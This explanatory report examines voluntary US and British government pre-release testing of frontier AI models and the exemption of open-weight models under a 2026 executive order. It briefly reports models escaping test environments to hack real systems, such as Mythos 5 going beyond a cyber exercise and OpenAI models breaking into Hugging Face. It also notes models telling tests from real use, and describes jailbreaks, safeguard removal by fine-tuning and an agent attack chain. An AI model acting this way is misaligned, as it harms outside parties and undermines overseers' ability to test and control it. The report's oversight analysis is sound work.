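# Voluntary government review of frontier AI models before release, when comparable open-weight models exist

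## Pre-release review and open-weight models: the basic ideas

Pre-release review is government testing of an AI model before its developer releases it. In the United States and Britain, state institutes test some frontier models (those at or near the highest level of ability reached so far) by agreement with the companies that build them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements between CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies can decline to take part without legal penalty. Other developers publish models of similar ability as files that anyone can download. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) counts four Chinese models among the most capable of these: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. What does a government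 gain by examining a model for a few weeks before release if people can already download a similar one?

### Model weights and how developers release them

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the outputs improve. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned, from French grammar to the ways web servers fail. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

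The developer of a closed model keeps that file on machines it controls. Users send requests and receive answers through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file itself. People often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers hold back the training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues describe access levels between these two extremes. The right-hand column below adds what the developer still controls at each level.

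| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Filter, log, change or withdraw it |
| API access | Build the model into their own software | The same, and cut off single customers |
| API access with fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own data | The same, and screen that data |
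| Open weights | Download, run, modify and pass on the model | Publish a new version that users may ignore |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer built it | The same as for open weights |

Two OpenAI releases show how open weights limit a developer's ability to fix a fault after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected file but could not have changed the copies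 already on other people's computers. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does little against someone who has kept a copy or knows where to find one.

Monitoring depends on the same control. The operator of an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also run filters that block dangerous requests, but these are separate software, so a person who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Safeguards trained into the weights are often only slightly harder to avoid, because a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them. Most users need not do this work themselves, since one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everybody else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the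 safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Closed models are also vulnerable to cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and thieves could steal their weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues think that misuse at the frontier would come mainly from well-resourced actors. Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can inspect the model directly, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and security teams can adapt the model to their own networks.

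A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot recall them afterward. For an open-weight model, test results can therefore change what the public receives only if they arrive before release.

### The steps of a review

A review first has to establish which models it covers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a classified measure of cyber ability. A threshold such as this, based on hacking skill, will not identify a model whose main danger is biological.

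Next the developer gives access, and the kind of access limits what testers can learn. Testers using the ordinary product see what a customer sees, including refusals. Executive Gov reports that developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. To answer other questions, testers need the weights, the training records or interviews with staff. Companies guard all of these, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to a few assessors under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The review window is the time between when the government receives the model and when the developer releases it more widely.

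Testing can take several forms. Specialists may try to break the model's safeguards, or have it look for flaws in real software. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and how well they do it with, say, only the internet. Because users can alter an open-weight model, evaluators also have to fine-tune it for harm themselves and test the result. Questioning the unaltered model establishes only a lower bound on what a determined user could extract. Frontier models, open or closed, also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem Tse and colleagues also raise, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence than it used to be.

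The testers then report their findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators, with redacted versions for everyone else. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An open-weight file does not change after release, but other people make modified versions of it that have not been tested.

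Finally, the developer may respond to the report by retraining the model, adding filters, limiting who can use it or postponing the release, or it may release the model unchanged. In a voluntary system, the developer makes this choice even if the report describes serious risks.

Open-weight developers can follow the same sequence if they choose. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, though with private testers. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Developers can therefore allow time for review before an open release, but they cannot correct the published copies afterwards.

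### Four purposes of review

Pre-release review can serve at least four purposes, although governments and companies speak of it as one thing. A comparable open-weight model affects each purpose differently.

The simplest purpose of review is to inform the government. Officials learn what a new model can do before the public has it, and can warn power grid operators or reconsider how quickly agencies patch their software. This information is no less useful, and perhaps more useful, when a comparable open-weight model exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier, so a test of today's best closed model is also a forecast of what anyone may soon be able to download.

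Review can also lead a developer to fix problems before release, such as a jailbreak or harmful behavior that testers found. These fixes protect the people who use that model, regardless of what other models are available. They help most against accidents, where nobody is trying to get around the safeguards. They help less against deliberate misuse, because a would-be attacker whose request the repaired model refuses can try a comparable open-weight model.

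The third job is to give defenders time. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, so if banks, hospitals and software makers have it some weeks before criminals do, they can find and fix some of the flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access", a policy that developers can apply loosely or strictly, from a preview open to all security developers to early access only for those who serve the highest-priority sectors. The executive order has a similar idea in its "trusted partners", organisations that receive a powerful model early. The benefit depends on defenders having a capability that attackers lack and installing repairs before attackers gain it. If an equally able model is already publicly available, the head start is gone, though early access may still help defenders who would otherwise have been slow to try any model.

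The fourth purpose, denial, is the one that a comparable open-weight model defeats. Suppose a government persuades a company to hold back a model because it could help someone break into a water utility. If that person can download another model that is just as useful for the attack, the delay burdens the company and its customers without hindering the attacker. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the American framework will not cover open models, so it leaves this gap in place.

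This conclusion is somewhat weaker for a model that is ahead of every open-weight model. No equal can be downloaded on the day it is finished, so holding it back does deny its abilities to others until one appears. The delay might also push that date back a little, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (a practice called distillation) and cannot do so until they have access to them. But the denial is temporary and its value depends on what people do with the time, so in practice it comes close to the third purpose.

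### Judging whether models are comparable

All of this depends on what "comparable" means, and overall rankings are a poor guide to that. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Bengio and colleagues use, combines 39 benchmarks into one score. On that scale, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Hedlin notes that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber skills alone at four to seven months. The estimates come from different dates, so part of the difference may be open-weight models catching up. Even so, a single score for general ability cannot show whether one model is as dangerous as another in a given field.

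Two open-weight models with the same general score might be equally useful to a hacker but very unequal in how much they help someone make a pathogen. One reason is their training data. A developer can remove texts on dangerous biology before training begins, and fine-tuning can't bring back material the model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, although one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is far less clear that filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Even where filtering succeeds, the protection is incomplete, since a user can give the model the missing documents along with the question.

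Safeguards complicate the comparison further. The relevant comparison is between the closed model with its filters on and the open-weight model with its safeguards removed, because those are the versions an attacker would use. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They also use separate "red lines" for different harms, including cyber offence, biological threats and large-scale manipulation.

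Whether withholding a model prevents a harm also depends on how capable a model the harm requires. If last year's models were already capable enough for a type of fraud, withholding this year's best closed or open models won't prevent it, and how those models compare is irrelevant. Withholding a closed model can still prevent an attack that is beyond every open-weight model, even if open-weight models match the best closed ones on most other tests.

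Researchers often frame such questions in terms of marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The idea is sound, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if evaluators compare each new model with the one before, each increase in risk may look negligible while the total grows. Developer A can cite developer B's model to argue that its own adds little risk, and a few months later B can cite A's model to argue the same about its next release.

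### Voluntary review, notification and licensing

In this report, review is voluntary if the law does not punish a developer for refusing it. A developer may still not feel free to refuse, since officials may press it informally and it may fear losing government contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI might withhold one as well. The institute could ask again but could not require either company to submit a model.

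A notification duty requires a developer to disclose certain information and penalizes failure to do so, but gives the authorities no power to stop a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act works broadly in this way. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not need its approval to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Act is being implemented.

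Under licensing, unlike voluntary review, a developer may not release a model until a regulator agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a "release gate" for high-risk models. If independent tests failed to show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising deployment. The American order expressly bars reading its review provisions as authorising any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

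Whether review is voluntary or mandatory is a separate question from how to deal with open-weight models. A licensing requirement binds only developers within the regulator's reach, and people may still be able to download a model published abroad. A voluntary system can in principle include open-weight developers anywhere, if they see a reason to join.

### Four older systems

Voluntary review in AI is only a few years old, so there is no evidence yet of how it holds up over decades. Four voluntary arrangements in other fields have longer records. Physicists held back papers on nuclear fission from 1939 onwards. American cryptographers sent drafts to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service. Companies consult the US Food and Drug Administration before they sell genetically engineered foods, and British editors take advice from a defence committee before they print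 certain stories. In each case, the review came before publication or sale, and others could always go ahead without it, such as a laboratory in another country, a researcher who ignored the request, a firm that skipped the consultation, or a foreign newspaper.

A published physics paper or encryption method is as hard to take back as a set of released weights. The food consultations are more like the review of a closed model, because a company can pull a food from the shelves.

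## Government testing agreements in the United States and Britain

### From Bletchley to five companies

Governments began testing frontier models before release after a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. Several governments and leading AI companies agreed there that governments should have a role in such tests, and Britain founded the institute now called UK AISI at the same time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its first two years of testing, which covered more than 30 systems. The United States set up its own institute after President Biden signed an executive order in autumn 2023. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to work together, and Anthropic let the British one test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

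On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Late that year the two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

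The American institute kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although many had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up the industry. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that both continue under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

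All five developers are American or American-owned, so they do not include the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models. CAISI has still evaluated DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without an agreement, but it had to wait for their release.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI can test a model before and after release, often using versions with reduced safeguards. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which presumably lets government specialists use secret material to judge how dangerous an answer is. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

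Neither announcement mentions any power to stop or delay a release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding.

NIST announced these agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders do not know how long before release a company should hand over a model or which models count as "major". They also do not know what a company may keep from the testers, who decides whether findings become public, or what changed when CAISI renegotiated the first two agreements. The administration has also withheld information about the wider testing framework it set up in June 2026. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, over a records lawsuit, but in November it declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information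 on AI Testing Framework*.

### What the testing has changed

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before release or what they found, so the figure shows only how much testing CAISI did. Two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 provide better evidence.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. Early access helped CAISI prepare by learning how the system worked, but its team found two security flaws only after release, when it attacked the public version. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work it combined them with a different kind of attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could, in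 some circumstances, have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI was able to fix the flaws within one business day because it ran the product on its own machines.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also exempted the testers' accounts from bans. The two teams met about once a week, and each time UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testing resumed. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by retraining some filters and changing product settings. Towards the end, UK AISI could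 still get past the full system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings and would probably have gotten a real attacker's account banned before the attack succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested early versions of the filters Anthropic uses to catch jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these. One finding led it to redesign the safeguards, because a patch would have left related attacks possible.

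Both companies chose what to disclose and had reason to present the work favourably. Still, their accounts are specific, and UK AISI welcomed them the same day in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Neither company mentions a finding that delayed or cancelled a release. Most of the repairs were to filters, monitoring and product settings, so the same work would do much less for an open-weight model.

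Testing also informs governments, whether or not a company changes anything, and they could act on the results without its agreement. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, though one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April the institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

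The tests themselves carry risks. UK AISI gave a later model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

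### Britain's access and its limits

UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" on its website. That access depends on the companies, and it has failed more than once.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to UK AISI, and published a document with a brief section on safety tests 22 days later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). The company replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5, but didn't say when. The disputed pledge, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, calls for outside evaluation "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or home governments. The lawmakers had a fair complaint about the spirit of the pledge, but its wording is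 too loose to clearly entitle any one institute to a model before release.

The next dispute concerned Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had given early access to comparable American organisations but not to UK AISI, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute, but the Gemini case contradicts this. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that this was a first for Anthropic, which fits the record better.

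Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more refusals because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Later in September, a report described a second refusal by Anthropic and a possible one by OpenAI. Testing resumed with the next Mythos model, 5.2, which UK AISI tested in a pre-release version.

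The public learns of such gaps mainly from journalists. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. He declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his answer.

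### Time, money and independence

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators usually have days rather than weeks to test a model. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix errors in their setup and repeat surprising results. In a short test, the more likely mistake is missing a dangerous ability, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring it out. Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. The 30-day window in the American executive order would be long by these standards if testers could use all of it.

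Britain has the larger operation, with roughly 100 employees at UK AISI in May 2026. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. The American figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November published by ABC News.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job in April 2026 after four days. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

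The American agency's name and mandate have changed. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the first renaming, to CAISI, moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The agency continued to evaluate models afterwards, so a new name need not change the daily work. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

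In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why. The government can still use unpublished results, but customers, foreign governments and independent researchers cannot check them.

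Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it in about April 2026. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

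Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A test result is more useful when it reaches someone who can act on it, and CAISI has had little influence of its own. But the White House also wants American companies to win a race with China, and now that the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice a softened finding.

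### Why companies take part

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they take part because governments have national security expertise that the companies lack. OpenAI adds that outside analysis catches problems it might otherwise miss and builds trust in its products. The ChatGPT Agent case makes their explanation believable, because the attack required a mix of skills that few product teams have.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the first agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. A company that already cooperates can argue that such laws are unnecessary. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that large technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House that August to keep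 their federal contracts. Anthropic offered the government expanded early access that summer while trying to end export controls on two of its models. It broke no law by withholding a model from Britain, but refusing the US government could have harmed it much more.

Given these motives, a company's signature is weak evidence that the agreements influence what it does. A company that expected to ignore every finding might still sign for the goodwill. A better test is whether a finding led the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. By that test, the agreements have had some influence on safeguards. UK AISI supplied over a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards that OpenAI acted on, even though those safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Neither company's account shows similar influence over whether or when to release a model.

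A Chinese developer of open-weight models has fewer reasons to sign a testing agreement. It has no American federal contracts to protect, and the kind of advice that OpenAI and Anthropic received would be less useful to it.

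## The June 2026 executive order and its exemption for open models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed federal agencies to set up a second kind of review alongside CAISI's agreements. This review covers only models that are unusually good at hacking, and security agencies have a leading role. The order does not mention open models. Officials exempted them two months later in a detailed framework that the White House has kept secret.

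### The text of Section 3

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to design the review. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST.

Their first task was to build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber abilities, and to choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to train for and hides from attackers which skills worry the government most. But it also prevents a developer from determining on its own whether its model is covered. Protect Democracy (2026) pointed out in its complaint to obtain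 the framework that the order never defines "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask during development whether a model will count as covered. It can then give the government access on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against insider leaks. It can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive the model early. The order states that early access is for secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria for who should get it.

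In the Federal Register text, the government's review period of up to 30 days comes before developers release a model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often place it just before public release instead. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government could review models for up to 30 days "before they launch", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described companies sharing models before releasing them to the public. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and allows the full 30 days, the first banks, utilities or software makers could have it on 31 March, when the usual press account would have the model available to the public. Under the order, public release would come later, after an early-access period for which the order sets no length.

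The government's 30 days help defenders only if officials pass on what they find. Section 2 of the order creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for this, which checks reported software flaws and coordinates the distribution of fixes. The section also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models where appropriate. But most defenders can't start searching their own systems with a new model until they receive it.

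Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered the government five would still comply with the order. A company could not use the order to enforce that limit in court, because under Section 5 it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The order also has few provisions about results. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and no clause lets them demand a repair or a delay.

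*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the final clause of Section 3, which disclaims compulsory licensing, rejects "an FDA for AI", an idea that had circulated in Washington for weeks. It adds that the same section creates the first thing a mandatory system would need, a government test for when a model has become dangerous. A later Congress or president could attach a legal duty to that existing test.

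### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences, both in Section 3. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

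Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry and said the document was otherwise much the same. Cooksey added that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

Even 14 days would have been more than twice as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ninety days would have allowed something like the institute's months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. But a three-month wait before even its first partners could use a model would have put a developer at a serious disadvantage, while open-weight competitors would have been free to release theirs.

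### The unpublished August framework

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune.

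Nearly everything known about the contents comes from anonymous sources who attended these discussions or heard about them. The right-hand column below is based on their accounts, mainly as reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| | Executive order (published) | August framework (anonymous sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks |
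| Open models | No mention | Left out, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release |
| Who is in charge | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Stage of the model | Developers may ask about models in development | As close to public release as possible |
| Security | "Appropriate" protection against leaks and misuse | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on access by "employees" |

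Sources told Axios that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) gives a somewhat narrower account, which is close to the order. It says the review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. If Axios' wording is accurate, officials may have extended the review beyond hacking to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

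A "state of the art" standard covers only the current leaders, even if the models just behind them can do everything that worried officials a year earlier. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. A fixed threshold would instead cover more and more models as developers improve, including those of second-rank companies.

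The limit on "employees" could be one of the framework's more important provisions, but Axios does not make clear whose employees it means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would address a risk that arises before any release. In July, for example, two of OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The limit would also be a heavy burden on a company, which would lose some use of its own best model for up to a month.

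Asking for nearly finished models lets testers see roughly what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to retrain the model if the testers find a serious problem. The developer will be more inclined to adjust a filter, the kind of fix that most of the earlier testing led to.

Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it risky to skip the review, especially if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. They had reason to worry, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate licensing bill as in effect formalising what the administration already does. The order itself gives officials no licensing power, so if companies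 treat the review as compulsory, it is because of what the government could do to them by other means.

### The case for leaving open models out

The White House declined to comment on the framework, so the public case for the exemption comes from outsiders. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes it most fully in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls one model, its safeguards and when customers get access, so a review can examine a definite product. Once a developer publishes weights, other people fine-tune the model, compress it, connect it to tools and create thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be out of date within days, while users still believed the government had approved whatever version they were running.

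This argument is right about safeguards, which fine-tuning can remove, and about the danger of a false seal of approval. It is less convincing about dangerous abilities. If the original model can help someone break into a network, many of its variants probably can too, and officials would want to know this before publication, while the developer can still hold the model back. Oktenli also wants open-weight developers to publish hashes of their models, which are short codes computed from a file that let users check whether a copy matches the original. A test result could then apply to one exact file, which would remove part of the difficulty.

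Oktenli's other main concern is cost. Small American developers cannot absorb months of legal and compliance work, unlike large ones, and China gains if American open models become slower and more expensive to release. These are mostly objections to mandatory testing. A small developer could decline a voluntary review, and few have models good enough at hacking to be covered. The argument is stronger for a developer near the frontier that competes directly with Chinese models, because it might permanently lose users during a month's delay.

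Oktenli also points out that the summer's hacking incidents involved closed models, in tests set up by their own developers or Britain's institute. The incidents are a good reason to secure unreleased closed models, but they are weak evidence that open models are safe. A developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, so similar incidents could go unreported.

A simpler defence is that the framework could never have reached the open models that most concern Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Companies cooperate because they want the American government's goodwill, and an anonymous source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". Hoefer sees limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate dispute,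 about access and government purchasing. This explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but it does not justify exempting Nvidia, an American company that took part in the meetings and publishes some of the leading American open models.

### The case against

Critics point to a gap in the framework's coverage. Nolan notes that it appears to leave out the open-weight models that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep releasing close behind the best American ones. Critics also object that the burden is uneven, since OpenAI must consider a month's review while a competitor that publishes its weights need not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser under President Biden, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, observed that the best open models and the best Chinese models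 are largely the same ones, and thought the administration seemed to fear a closed American oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

The objection about China mixes the effect of reviewing closed models with the effect of exempting open ones. Reviewing American closed models may help Chinese developers, who can release while an American company waits. Exempting open models adds nothing to that advantage, because Chinese developers would not have submitted their models anyway. If officials ended the exemption, the burden would fall on American companies such as Nvidia, and Chinese developers might gain a little more. Anyone worried mainly about competition with China should therefore prefer a shorter review, or measures aimed directly at Chinese models, over a wider framework.

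A better reason to end the exemption is that it leaves a gap in the review's coverage. The gap matters most when an American developer is about to publish an open model that passes the NSA's threshold. This may not have happened yet, since Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models did not match the top American ones. When it does, the government could learn of the model's abilities at the same time as everybody else. The exemption also gives a developer that wants to avoid the review a reason to publish its model's weights, the one form of release it cannot undo. Companies that make their money by selling access to closed models are unlikely to do this, but a company that was undecided about publishing might.

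Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption. Nolan found that they were unsure whether they were allowed to submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework may therefore spare open-weight developers a delay but deny them a credential that helps sell software to banks and federal agencies. Allowing them to submit models, without expecting them to, might suit them better than excluding them.

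### A possible extension

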